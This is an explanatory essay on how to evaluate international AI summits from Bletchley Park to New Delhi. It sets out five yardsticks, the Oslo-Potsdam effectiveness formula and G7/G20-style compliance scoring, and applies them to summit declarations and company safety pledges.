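# How to judge whether an international AI summit succeeded

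## What AI summits produce and why verdicts on them differ

AI summits are meetings where governments, AI companies, researchers and campaigners discuss artificial intelligence and announce what they plan to do about it. The United Kingdom hosted the first in a linked series at Bletchley Park in November 2023, followed by South Korea in Seoul, France in Paris and India in New Delhi. Switzerland is due to host the next in Geneva in June 2027.

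The summit series has no founding treaty, permanent secretariat or fixed membership. Each host chooses the guests, the agenda and the title. The titles have moved from "safety" at Bletchley to "action" in Paris and then "impact" in New Delhi. In *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), the Washington think tank Brookings interprets this as a shift from the risks of AI towards its spread and its use in development. Because no charter defines what a summit should achieve, anyone who judges one has to supply their own standard.

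| | Bletchley Park | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 1–2 November 2023 | 21–22 May 2024 | 10–11 February 2025 | 16–20 February 2026 |
| Host | UK | South Korea, with the UK | France, with India | India |
| Countries represented | 28, plus the EU | At least 28, plus the EU | Over 100 | About 118 |
| Main document | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul Declaration | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | New Delhi Declaration |
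| Who signed | All 28 and the EU | 10 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission; not the US or UK | 88 countries and organisations by 21 February 2026, 91 by 24 February |
| Main company pledge | Independent testing of their next models | Frontier AI Safety Commitments (16 companies) | Investment in France, part of a €109 billion total | New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments |
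| Main body or report | UK AI Safety Institute; an international scientific report | Plan for a network of AI safety institutes | Current AI, a fund for public-interest AI | Trusted AI Commons |

Counts of attendees and signatories vary by source and by document. The UK government (2023), in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, lists 28 countries and the EU, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. But Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy, put attendance at 27 countries, perhaps because they leave out the host. At Seoul, ten countries and the EU agreed the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed a ministers' statement the next day, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). China took part in person, according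 to the UK government (2024), but signed neither. For Paris, the list published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has 60 entries, while *France's AI Action Summit*, by the think tank CSIS, counts 61.

The number of endorsers of the New Delhi Declaration rose after the summit. India announced 88 on 21 February 2026, the day after the summit closed, and its IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said they were 86 countries and two international organisations, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, and on 24 February the news agency IANS reported the new total in *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). That makes 89 countries and two organisations, so headlines about "91 nations" slightly overstate the number of countries.

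### Five kinds of result

The declaration gets most of the attention. Its usual weakness comes from the number of governments that have to agree on the text. In *Devoid of any meaning* (Davies, 2025), Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique says that drafting among so many countries tends to end at the smallest common denominator. Sharma (2026) makes the same point about New Delhi in *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines*, calling the text broad and generic.

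Company pledges are a second kind of summit outcome. The UK government announced that 16 companies at Seoul had promised, among other things, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks. At New Delhi, companies instead agreed to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems and to test those systems better in languages that developers have neglected (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*).

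A summit can also leave behind an institution or a recurring report. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, around the time of the Bletchley summit. Governments at Bletchley also backed a scientific report on AI risks, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. By the Paris summit, this had become the International AI Safety Report. *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?*, by the trade association techUK, describes it as the work of 96 experts.

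Summits also produce funding announcements, but the headline figure rarely matches what anyone has paid so far. Days before the Paris summit, the chair of the French parliament's foreign affairs committee spoke of a foundation for public-interest AI with €2.5 billion over five years, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025). Current AI, the venture launched at the summit, started with $400 million. In New Delhi, Vaishnaw, the minister, said he expected over $200 billion of investment within two years. The two largest Indian pledges that Nolan lists, $110 billion from Reliance and $100 billion from Adani, run over seven years and until 2035, respectively. If they make up much of Vaishnaw's total, most of it cannot arrive within two years.

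The last kind of result, private diplomacy, leaves the least evidence. Organisers kept the press out of Bletchley's roundtables. India joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains, on the sidelines of its own summit, a step that may matter more than anything in the summit's declaration. Outsiders usually learn of such deals only if the parties announce them.

No court can enforce what AI summits produce. A treaty binds the states that consent to it, and a breach has legal consequences. Governments at AI summits avoid that effect by choosing verbs such as "resolve", "affirm" and "plan", often qualified by "as appropriate" or "depending on their circumstances". Company pledges are voluntary, a government can close an institute it funds, and an investment announcement gives the other participants no legal claim to the money. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the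 AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that several participants suggested the voluntary commitments would in due course need a legal or regulatory footing.

Soft commitments are also useful because they are easier for governments to sign. The United States did not sign the Paris statement, but a year later it endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which refers to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks. At the New Delhi summit, the White House's Michael Kratsios said that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Brookings takes this as a possible sign that Washington will accept cooperation as long as it isn't bound by it.

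### One pledge and the terms for judging it

International relations scholars call such texts soft law, meaning written international commitments that are not legally binding. A few more terms help distinguish questions that people tend to confuse when they argue about summits, and one Bletchley pledge can illustrate all of these terms.

On 2 November 2023 the leaders of ten countries and the EU met executives from Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), they agreed to work together to test the next generation of models, before and after release, for dangers to national security, safety and society. The companies committed to supporting independent evaluation of their next models.

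A summit's *output* is what it puts on paper or sets up. Here that is the statement and the new British institute that was to do much of the testing. The *outcome* is the change in behaviour that follows, which here would be developers giving testers access to unreleased models and fixing what they find. The *impact* is the change in the underlying problem, which here would be less harm from dangerous models. Each step can fail even when the one before it succeeds. Greg Clark, who then chaired the House of Commons science committee, welcomed the testing agreement and said that a government which found something dangerous would have to act. "But the mechanism for acting has not been determined," he told PoliticsHome, in *AI Safety Summit Lauded As "Success" But MPs Question What's Next*.

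*Compliance* is the match between what a party promised and what it did, whatever the cause. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of four major developers that had agreed to pre-release testing had yet to give the British institute access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. That would be a compliance rate of one in four after six months, but the statement names ten companies and sets no deadline for any of them. It is also unclear whether a developer should be counted as failing if it had no new model to release in those months, and so nothing to hand over.

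*Effectiveness*, the change an agreement causes compared with what would have happened without it, is harder to establish. A developer that already planned to open its models to government testers can comply fully with a pledge to do so, even though the pledge changed nothing. Conversely, a company that promises early access to every model and then gives late access to one has broken its pledge, but the pledge still had an effect if the company would otherwise have given no access.

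Seven developers published their AI safety policies on 27 October 2023, five days before the Bletchley summit opened. The summit may have prompted them, or they may have been about to publish anyway, and the date is consistent with both.

### The same summit, opposite verdicts

Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2024* (2024) reports that the British government announced a "world-first agreement" on Bletchley's opening day, and that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, still called the summit "a great success" in May 2024. According to PoliticsHome, the Conservative MP Matt Warman thought the summit had succeeded simply by bringing Chinese, American and European representatives together, "talking the same language". More than 100 trade unions and civil society organisations called the summit a "missed opportunity". In an open letter that Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit review* describes, they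 objected that it favoured speculative future risks over existing harms, shut workers out and was dominated by big technology firms.

Warman and the unions both judged the summit by who attended. Warman looked at the presence of rival governments, while the unions looked at the presence of people whose jobs and rights AI affects, so they could both be right. Mary Towers of the Trades Union Congress was already discussing the letter in public the day before the summit opened, so it could judge only the guest list and agenda, not the results. Jack Stilgoe, a professor at University College London, had given a similar warning beforehand, but once the summit was under way he said he was "pleasantly surprised" by the range of people involved. He worried that people might treat the agreement as "job done", when he wanted ongoing collaboration built into institutions.

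Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also used the phrase "missed opportunity" in its statement on the Paris summit, but meant nearly the opposite. It said leaders had neglected three subjects: keeping democracies ahead in AI, the security risks of advanced systems, and the disruption of labour markets. The unions had criticised Bletchley for dwelling on future dangers, while Anthropic thought Paris gave them too little attention, though both were concerned about jobs. Both verdicts rest on a view about what governments should discuss. Anthropic is also an interested party, since it competes with the Chinese developers that it wants democracies to stay ahead of.

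French officials had a different test in mind. Five days before the summit, Anne Bouverot, President Macron's envoy for it, told the Assemblée nationale that it had "un objectif économique clair" (a clear economic aim), which was to put France and Europe on the world map of AI. She also named diplomatic aims, among them a consensus on inclusive development, but the economic aim is the easiest to declare met. France announced €109 billion of investment, some €50 billion of which was to come from the United Arab Emirates. *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, by the state agency Business France, concluded that France and Europe had "confirmed their place at the heart of the global AI ecosystem". The French newsletter cafetech, in *Des milliards pour l'IA... et rien d'autre* ("billions for AI... and nothing else"), did not dispute the sum but objected that a summit should have more than investment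 to show.

Other critics of the Paris summit objected to the text of its statement. Galissaire complained that on fundamental rights the signatories "just committed to talking more", a promise nobody could check. Britain gave a related reason for not signing when its spokesperson told the Financial Times that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. Critics can consistently fault a summit's promises and still approve of its agenda. Galissaire welcomed the planned observatory on AI's energy use. Müller and Spielkamp, who direct the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, put "a missed opportunity?" in the headline of *AI Action Summit in Paris*, but they credit the summit with bringing AI's sustainability into international politics to stay.

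Verdicts on the New Delhi summit differed in the same way. An official release called the declaration "a significant milestone in global cooperation on artificial intelligence" and cited the breadth of its support, 88 endorsements, as evidence, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026), whose headline gives the wrong number. Brookings, whose authors took part, criticised how little governing went on, calling the event "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, told Nolan that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors with more urgency than ever, but that none of this had reached the official outcome. Sharma thought little of the declaration's wording but highly of its list of endorsers, which includes the US, China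 and Russia, and both Iran and Israel.

### Five yardsticks

Most of these disagreements arise because people judge summits by five different standards and seldom say which they are using. The first is whether governments and companies carried out their pledges. The second is whether the summit created institutions that outlast the host's term as chair. The third is whether it changed norms (shared expectations about how governments and companies should behave) or governments' agendas. The fourth is who took part and whether they influenced the result. The fifth is whether AI developers now build, test or release their models differently.

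The French and Indian governments both cited investment in their countries as evidence that their summits had succeeded. Investment is a fair measure of what the host gained, but not of a summit's international success, because a host could attract billions while governments and developers elsewhere changed nothing.

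## Choosing the goal, the comparison and the date of judgement

To reach a verdict with any of the five yardsticks, an evaluator also has to decide whose goal to hold the summit to, what to compare the result with, and on what date to judge it. A different choice can reverse the verdict even when everyone agrees on the facts.

### Whose goal

The easiest goals to find are the host's own. The UK government published five objectives for Bletchley on 4 September 2023, eight weeks before the summit opened:

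1. a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) and of the need for action;
2. a process for future international collaboration on frontier AI safety;
3. appropriate measures for individual organisations to take to make frontier AI safer;
4. areas for potential collaboration on safety research, including tests of what models can do and new standards;
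5. a showcase of how safe development would let people use AI for good globally.

Most of these goals are easy to meet. A list of research topics would meet the fourth, and holding the event would nearly meet the fifth. Only the third directly concerns what developers do, and the government could meet it by naming suitable measures, even if no company adopted them.

On the closing day, the UK government reported its results under these same five headings. It listed the declaration, the scientific report and the testing plan under the first four, and an £80 million programme for responsible AI in Africa under the fifth. It also listed eight "more ambitious policies" for later summits to take up. These included a rule that some models count as dangerous until proven safe, government testing during training runs, and standards for how often a model may fail. Judged by its five objectives, Bletchley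 was close to a complete success. Someone who thinks severe risks call for those stronger measures could say the summit put off the main work.

John Kirton sees the same weakness in the work of the research group he directs at the University of Toronto. Since 1996 the group has assessed each G7 or G8 summit (the yearly meeting of large industrial democracies, which Russia joined in 1998) by the objectives it obtained. Kirton (2004) notes in *Explaining G8 Effectiveness* that such a score depends on the coder's judgement and on how ambitious the summit was to begin with. A host can therefore improve its score by aiming low. One advantage of stated objectives is that a host who publishes them beforehand cannot pick the goals afterwards to suit the results.

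Outside experts can set a harder test. In January 2025, about three weeks before the Paris summit, Dennis, Clifford and three colleagues published *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* through GovAI, a British research organisation that studies AI governance. The paper set three criteria: the summit should secure the future of the summit series, engage the US and China at a senior level, and show progress on earlier safety commitments while setting new targets.

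Paris passed the simplest version of the first criterion, since the series has continued. But the series lacks most of the structure that Dennis and colleagues thought it needed to stay useful: a regular schedule, a narrower scope centred on advanced AI safety, and a more transparent way of choosing hosts. They thought the existing interval of six to nine months might suit such a fast-moving technology, though they conceded that it would be hard to keep up. The gap has since grown to twelve months between Paris and New Delhi, and will be about sixteen between New Delhi and Geneva. The scope has also widened.

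Paris met the second criterion if senior attendance is enough. The US vice-president, JD Vance, and a Chinese vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, both came. But Vance said in his speech that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and the US then declined to sign the statement. China signed it, whereas at Seoul the US had signed and China had not. If the goal was to "re-secure commitments from both nations", as the researchers also put it, Paris regained China's commitment but lost that of the US.

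On the third criterion, much of the promised work existed by the summit, including the full International AI Safety Report. Some of the companies that had promised safety frameworks by Paris published them in the preceding days, and others missed the deadline. The summit did little with this work. Its statement noted the earlier voluntary commitments but neither reported who had kept them nor set new targets, so Paris served as a deadline but hardly as the "global forum for tracking progress" that GovAI's researchers had in mind.

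These criteria are independent of the French government, but they aren't neutral. GovAI had co-hosted a conference on the company commitments with the British AI Safety Institute in November 2024, so its third criterion partly measures a process it had helped to run. The French programme had five tracks, with safety inside the one on trust. The criteria don't cover the other four tracks or the investment that French officials wanted, so France could fall short on all three criteria and still achieve its own aims.

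A judge can also measure a summit against what the problem requires, regardless of what anyone has promised. No host can lower this standard, but applying it requires some agreement on what the problem is, and the unions and Anthropic had very different problems in mind when each spoke of a missed opportunity. A two-day meeting will nearly always fail this standard, so it is better for measuring how much remains to be done than for deciding whether a particular host did well.

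Nicholas Bayne, a former British diplomat who has studied the G7 for decades, judges each summit by the purposes for which leaders created the series. Bayne (2005), in *Has the G8 Summit Met Its Objectives?*, names three: political leadership that breaks bureaucratic deadlocks, reconciling domestic with international pressures, and joint management of the world economy by Europe, North America and Japan. He judged that the summits since 1998 had done well on leadership and joint management, but much less well on overcoming resistance at home. His standard is the same for every host and does not change with governments or fashion. The AI summits have no quite equivalent standard. Bletchley's five objectives come closest, but one government set them for one meeting, and later hosts set their own.

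### Compared with what

Comparing a summit with earlier ones is easy because the numbers of countries, signatures and pledges are public, but it shows little beyond the trend. New Delhi drew about four times as many countries as Bletchley. That is progress if the aim is inclusion, but it may be a drawback if the aim is a precise agreement among the countries that host leading developers. A lucky first meeting can also distort the comparison. Bayne says that the monetary agreement at the first G7 summit, in 1975, gave people a false idea of what summits could usually achieve. Bletchley, where both the US and China signed, may have created similar expectations for AI summits.

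The other comparisons are with a world in which there was no summit and with the best achievable result. Both come from research on international regimes, the rules and institutions that states set up to manage a shared problem such as air pollution. The political scientist Arild Underdal proposed them as two separate standards in 1992. *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness* (Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal, 2003) explains that comparing the actual result with what would have happened without the regime shows whether the regime mattered. Comparing it with the "collective optimum", the best result the parties could have achieved together, shows how far the regime solved the problem, since even a regime that clearly mattered may leave most of the problem unsolved.

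Carsten Helm and Detlef Sprinz later combined the two standards in one score, now known as the Oslo-Potsdam formula:

**E = (actual − no-agreement) / (optimum − no-agreement)**

The score is the improvement the agreement brought about divided by the improvement that was available. A score of 0 means the agreement changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it achieved everything possible.

For example, companies promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks. Suppose 12 of the 20 companies that have signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments have done so, and the optimum is all 20. The formula also needs a counterfactual baseline, which is the number that would have published a framework without the pledge. Nobody knows that number, so every figure in the first column below is an assumption.

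| Assumed baseline | Frameworks credited to the pledge | Improvement available | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 20 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 9 | 17 | 0.53 |
| 9 | 3 | 11 | 0.27 |
| 12 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

The baseline should be 3 if only a few safety-minded developers would have published a framework unprompted, and 9 if many of the others would have followed them anyway, to reassure customers or to get ahead of regulators. Raising the baseline from 3 to 9 roughly halves the score, even though the companies have done the same things in both cases. The baseline is subtracted from both the top and the bottom of the formula, so raising it by six removes two-thirds of the top but only about a third of the bottom.

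The row with a baseline of 0 gives the compliance rate, 12 out of 20, or 0.60. Anyone who cites that rate as the summit's effect implicitly assumes that no company would have published a framework without the summit. No positive baseline gives a score above 0.60, so the compliance rate is the highest estimate of the summit's effect that these figures allow.

The verdict also depends on how much history the judge removes. Hovi and colleagues recommend a "minimal-rewrite rule", which means changing as little of the past as possible when imagining the alternative. Under this rule, a judge of the Seoul summit would remove the Seoul pledge but keep the Bletchley summit and the safety policies that seven developers published just before it. A judge of the whole series would remove Bletchley too, and perhaps those policies. The second baseline is likely to be lower, so the series could earn a higher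 score than the Seoul summit for the same frameworks.

The optimum is just as open to argument. Hovi and colleagues advise against using an agreement's own short-term targets, which here would mean an optimum of 20, the number of companies that signed. Doing so confuses compliance with effectiveness and leaves out parties that never signed but still contribute to the problem. Parties also tend to accept only the targets that they are able and willing to meet. If ten more developers outside the pledge also ought to have frameworks, the optimum becomes 30, and the score drops to 0.33 with a baseline of 3 and to 0.14 with a baseline of 9. The score would still give a thin framework the same weight as a demanding one.

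### Can anyone measure the baseline and the optimum?

The best-known critic of the formula, Oran Young, objects that neither quantity can be determined. Helm and Sprinz defined the baseline in theory as a Nash equilibrium, in which each government does the best it can for itself given what the others do. Young replied that many situations can have several equilibria, and that the analyst then cannot tell which would have come about. He also thought that this approach assumes the least possible cooperation without an agreement, and so gives agreements too much credit. And he argued that it ignores economic, demographic and technological change, which may alter the problem more than governments do. This last objection is serious for AI, since a developer might write a safety framework simply because its newest model alarmed its staff.

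Young called the optimum "an essentially contested concept", and experts disagree about what the best result would be. A score based on a single goal also leaves out side effects and who gains and who loses, so an agreement that does more harm than good overall could still score highly.

Hovi and colleagues agree that there can be many equilibria and that no model contains every relevant cause. Their main defence is that analysts can often get the direction of a difference right when they cannot get the exact number. If the estimates for two agreements are wrong by about the same amount, the comparison between them may still hold. In a second article, *Regime Effectiveness and the Oslo-Potsdam Solution* (2003), they add that most rival methods test only whether a regime made a difference, not how close it came to solving the problem. In *Determining Regime Effectiveness* (2003), Young credits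 the approach with making regimes easier to compare, but says that the revised version still fails to solve the basic problems with the baseline and the optimum.

The defence based on direction works less well for AI summits than for the pollution treaties it was designed for. Emissions of the same gas can be compared across countries, but companies promised safety frameworks at Seoul and usage statistics and language testing at New Delhi. There is no reason to expect the errors in two such different baselines to be alike, so ranking the two summits by their scores would mean very little. The formula is more useful for making someone who says that a summit "worked" give a number for what would have happened anyway.

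Hovi and colleagues list five ways to make that number less arbitrary: panels of experts, simulations of political decisions, cost-benefit models, the situation before the agreement, and statistical models that separate an agreement's effect from other causes. Statistical models would be hard to apply to only four summits and twenty companies. Expert panels look more practical, and researchers have used them most often for environmental agreements. For AI, a panel might include former company staff, regulators and safety researchers, each estimating separately how many frameworks would exist today without the pledge. Earlier studies mostly averaged such answers into one figure, but Hovi and colleagues suggest looking at the whole spread. If the panel's answers ran from 3 to 9, the score should be reported as a range from 0.27 to 0.53.

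Journalists and politicians tend to use the situation before the agreement as the baseline, because it needs no guesswork. The flaw in this comparison is that everything that has changed since is credited to the summit. Hovi and colleagues point out that studying a shorter period reduces this flaw, but that a very short period leaves little time for any effect to appear. The choice of baseline therefore depends on the date of judgement. Grundig (2012) argues in *Dealing with the temporal domain of regime effectiveness* that the Oslo-Potsdam approach does not deal with time adequately.

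### When to look

On the closing day of a summit, observers can see its outputs and its guest list, but not whether participants will keep their promises. Most verdicts from the press and the hosts are made at this point, and they can go out of date quickly. Kirton (2018), in *A G7 Summit of Significant Success at Charlevoix 2018*, thought that the G7 meeting in Canada deserved a B+ when it ended. Shortly afterwards, two tweets from President Trump, who had already left, threatened to turn it into a public relations failure.

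The next summit is the usual date for checking pledges. Kirton (2026) argues in *G20@20 Review's Recommendations and G20 Compliance* that leaders' commitments mean little in practice unless governments carry them out before the following summit. By then an observer can see whether companies have published what they promised, whether a new institute has staff, and whether a fund has received any money. At Seoul, the companies accepted this timetable when they promised to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit.

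The gaps between AI summits vary, however, so using the next summit as the deadline gives some pledges more time than others. Governments and companies had about six and a half months between Bletchley and Seoul, while those that made pledges at New Delhi will have some sixteen months before Geneva. New Delhi's pledges might therefore show a better record than Bletchley's only because of the extra time. Checking every pledge after a fixed period, say twelve months, would be fairer. The G20 raised a similar problem when its leaders began meeting twice a year. Kirton (2010), in *Assessing G8 and G20 Performance, 1975–2009*, notes that a six-month window can miss yearly events such as national budgets, in which governments carry out much of what they have promised.

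Some results take several years to appear. In 1990, 1991 and 1992 the G7 leaders promised to complete a round of world trade negotiations by the end of the year, and each time their own disputes over agriculture stopped them. They made a similar promise in 1993 and kept it (Bayne, 2003). Someone judging each summit after a year would have recorded three failures and one success, and might have missed that the leaders settled the issue after repeatedly returning to it. Bayne's *G8 Performance from Birmingham to Evian and Beyond* concludes that summits rarely solve a problem at the first attempt and that most of their successes came from taking up the same subject year after year. This kind of repetition is difficult at the AI summits because each host can choose a new theme.

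It also takes time to see whether a new institution works. The 1972 UN environment conference in Stockholm led to the UN Environment Programme, according to the research institute IISD, but nobody leaving the conference could have known how long the programme would last or what it would do. A late judgement, however, makes it harder to isolate the summit's effect. A developer's conduct in 2030 will reflect new laws, accidents, competition and several more summits, so separating out the influence of one meeting in 2023 will be largely guesswork. Soon after a summit, evaluators can connect results to it with some confidence, but they have few results to judge. It therefore makes sense to judge the same summit more than once and to date each verdict.

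### How scholars have graded other summits

Bayne used the simplest method, giving each summit a letter grade. He and the political scientist Robert Putnam began grading the G7 summits in their book *Hanging Together*, and Bayne continued alone. Kirton (2003) explains in *Summit Achievement Grades, by Cycle, 1975-2002* that the grades reward the overall importance of the cooperative agreements leaders reached, including new institutions. The average is a C+. Germany hosted the summits with the highest and lowest grades of that period, an A in 1978 and an E in 1985. The A was for a deal in which governments traded concessions on economic stimulus, energy and trade. Putnam and Bayne regarded such joint packages as the highest form of cooperation and simply sharing information as the lowest.

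A letter grade can combine very different achievements, and readers understand it at once, but it leaves out most of what happens after the summit. The 1987 summit got a D, although its compliance score in Kirton's data was 93.3, one of the highest. The 1983 summit got a B despite a compliance score below zero. Kirton found that the grades did not correlate with any of the five summit functions he measured, and he called them inadequate as a sole measure of performance. Bayne later specified his criteria, first five and then six: leadership, effectiveness, solidarity, durability, acceptability and consistency. But a grade still depends on one well-informed person's opinion of what matters.

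Kirton's alternative splits a summit's work into six functions: helping leaders politically at home, letting them deliberate, setting principles, making decisions, delivering on those decisions, and developing lasting institutions of global governance. Kirton answers the complaint that a summit is only a photo opportunity with "Indeed it is", and counts the photograph as part of the first function, helping leaders at home. Each function has indicators, such as the number of words in the communiqué, the number of commitments, compliance scores and the number of new ministerial bodies. He suggested giving more weight to the later functions because their effects reach further and last longer.

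This is easier to check than a letter grade, and it would work quite well for AI summits because it covers pledges, norms and institutions separately. But it can reward a summit just for issuing more text. The 2004 G8 summit issued 38,517 words, the most in Kirton's table, yet Bayne gave it a C+ and thought the documents of that period uneven in quality. There is also no baseline, so the compliance scores include what governments would have done anyway. Kirton mentions a more direct test, the number of lives saved by what a summit did, but his table has no column for it. Filling one in would require the kind of counterfactual estimate that Young distrusts.

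In *The Johannesburg summit and sustainable development* (2002), the researchers Gill Seyfang and Andrew Jordan examined the effectiveness of a different sort of meeting, the UN environment conference with thousands of participants. Seyfang's *Environmental mega-conferences* (2003) lists six functions of these conferences: setting global agendas, encouraging "joined-up thinking" across policy areas, endorsing common principles, providing leadership, building institutional capacity, and making global governance more legitimate by including more people. The list suits Paris and New Delhi better than a scheme designed for meetings of eight leaders, because it treats inclusion as one of the purposes of the meeting.

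The six functions do not include carrying out the agreements, so an AI summit could score well on all six even if every company that made a pledge there ignored it. Seyfang expected agreements to be carried out and monitored in other forums, and so could call the 2002 Johannesburg summit in many ways a wasted opportunity while defending such conferences as important. A later chapter, *Do we need more global sustainability conferences* (2012), takes the opposite view of their future, arguing that their main function was to set agendas, that the world now knows what its environmental problems are, and that governments should get on with what they have already agreed.

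## Scoring whether pledges were carried out

The first yardstick is whether governments and companies carried out their pledges, and there is a well-established method for measuring this. Kirton's G7 Research Group scores how well G7 governments comply with their commitments, and in 2009 a related group began doing the same for the G20, a forum of large economies. An evaluator could apply their method to an AI summit with few changes.

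### The procedure

1. Copy every possible commitment out of the summit's documents.
2. Set aside the sentences that only state a belief.
3. If too many commitments remain, choose a sample by a stated rule.
4. For each one, write down what would count as full, partial and no compliance.
5. Fix the dates between which an action counts.
6. Gather the evidence and score each party on each commitment.
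7. Average the scores.
8. Publish the scores with the evidence, so that others can correct them.

The second step needs a definition of a commitment. *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025) defines one as "a discrete, specific, publicly expressed, collectively agreed statement of intent", and adds that members must promise future action towards an identified target. "AI poses serious risks" does not qualify because it promises no action, while "we will publish a framework by February" does. Much summit language, such as "we recognise the need for", falls in between, and the evaluator should apply the same rule to all of it.

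The fourth step has to come before the sixth, because a judge who already knows that a company has published a two-page document may be tempted to decide that two pages are enough.

The Toronto groups give +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to comply or doing the opposite of what the commitment requires. They then convert the average score, S, into a percentage, P:

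**P = 50 × (S + 1)**

So −1 becomes 0%, 0 becomes 50%, and +1 becomes 100%.

### What the Rio scores mean

G20 leaders made 174 commitments at their summit in Rio de Janeiro in November 2024. Wu and Kaur's team scored 21 members on whether they carried out 13 of them. The average score was +0.40, or 70%. The European Union and Brazil, which hosted the summit, scored highest at 92%, and the United States scored lowest at 27%.

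It is easy to read 27% as the share of its promises that the United States kept, but the formula does not measure that. The scores for individual commitments show how different records can produce the same percentage, and how similar ones can produce different percentages:

| Member | Full | Partial | None | Score | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 8 | 4 | 1 | +0.54 | 77% |
| Germany | 7 | 6 | 0 | +0.54 | 77% |
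| Saudi Arabia | 2 | 9 | 2 | 0.00 | 50% |
| United States | 2 | 3 | 8 | −0.46 | 27% |

Saudi Arabia and the United States each complied fully with two of 13 commitments. Saudi Arabia scored almost twice as high because most of its other scores were 0 rather than −1. A government with "work in progress" on all 13 commitments would also get 50%. So would one that kept half of a longer list and broke the rest, though most people would judge those two records very differently.

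The commitment on humanitarian aid and the protection of civilians in Gaza and Lebanon had the lowest score of the 13, at 48%. Sixteen of the 21 members received a 0, the score for partial compliance, so the 48% doesn't mean that half of the needed aid arrived or that half of the members kept their word. Publishing the numbers of full, partial and failed cases beside each average would take little space and prevent most of these misreadings.

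The conversion also makes it risky to compare figures from different studies. In an early attempt at such scoring, *Economic Summit Declarations, 1975–1989* (1992), the economists George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels found an average of about 0.31 for the economic pledges of the first fifteen G7 summits, where 1 meant complete fulfilment. The Toronto formula would turn that score into about 65%, but reading it as 31% makes compliance appear to have more than doubled by Rio, which scored 70%. The two studies also measured different things. Von Furstenberg and Daniels looked largely at economic results, such as whether inflation fell as leaders had promised. The Toronto groups look at what governments did, and a government can take every step it promised and still miss its inflation target.

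### Which pledges and which evidence

Wu and Kaur scored 13 commitments, about 7% of the 174 made at Rio. In *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*, van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026) scored 20 of 148 commitments, about 14%, and found average compliance of 80%. Neither sample is random. The G20 team looks for commitments that reflect the breadth of the agenda and the host's priorities, and that members can measurably carry out, at least to some degree, within a year. These criteria suit a yearly report, but they tend to leave out slow and difficult promises, so the sample's average may not hold for all 174 Rio commitments.

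Choosing commitments that reflect the host's priorities may also raise the host's score. Brazil tied for first when it hosted at Rio, and Canada came second of eight when it hosted at Kananaskis. Another possible explanation is that hosts work harder on their own summits, and the scores are consistent with either.

The wording of the selected commitments matters even more. The highest score at Rio, 93%, went to "We support reliable, diversified, sustainable and responsible supply chains for energy transitions". Another of the 13 begins "We recognize the need for" deep cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, which on a strict reading is a belief. At Kananaskis, leaders reiterated their commitment to peace in the Middle East and scored 81%. They also promised to develop a roadmap for trade in critical minerals, with criteria for a minimum standard, and scored 31%, the lowest of the 20. Many different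 acts could count as supporting peace, but only a roadmap would fulfil the minerals pledge. A sample with more pledges of that kind might well have produced a lower average. The G20's 2023 pledge on AI scored 100%, but that score also needs to be read alongside the pledge's wording.

Both groups rely on public information, including media reports. This favours governments that announce what they do, and an analyst who finds nothing cannot always tell whether a government acted quietly or not at all. The problem is worse for AI companies, because much of what they have promised, such as giving government testers access to unreleased models, happens in private. One remedy is to ask the companies, as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) does. It grades nine developers using public documents and a questionnaire, which five of them answered. But its statement that Anthropic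 has put most of its safety framework into practice rests on Anthropic's own answers. An evaluator who uses such answers should mark them as company claims and, if possible, give a second score that leaves them out.

A score also depends on the period it covers. Rio's average was 64% at the interim count, which ended on 31 May 2025, and 70% in the final report. The G7 group's figure for Kananaskis rose from 75% to 80% between its two counts. The end date matters because a few months can change a score by several points, but Wu and Kaur give two end dates for their final count, 20 August and 5 November 2025. Their online version also gives 31 May. These are probably editing slips in a report of more than 1,500 pages. The group publishes its full table of scores and invites corrections, so readers can at least check the arithmetic.

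### The Seoul pledge

At the Seoul summit, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will handle severe risks from their models. This promise is among the easiest AI summit pledges to score because it names the parties, what they owe and the deadline. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in a public archive of AI policy documents, commits the companies to showing how they have met their commitments by publishing "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the Paris summit. The promise in the same document "to work toward information sharing" is harder to score, because a company could keep it without ever sharing anything.

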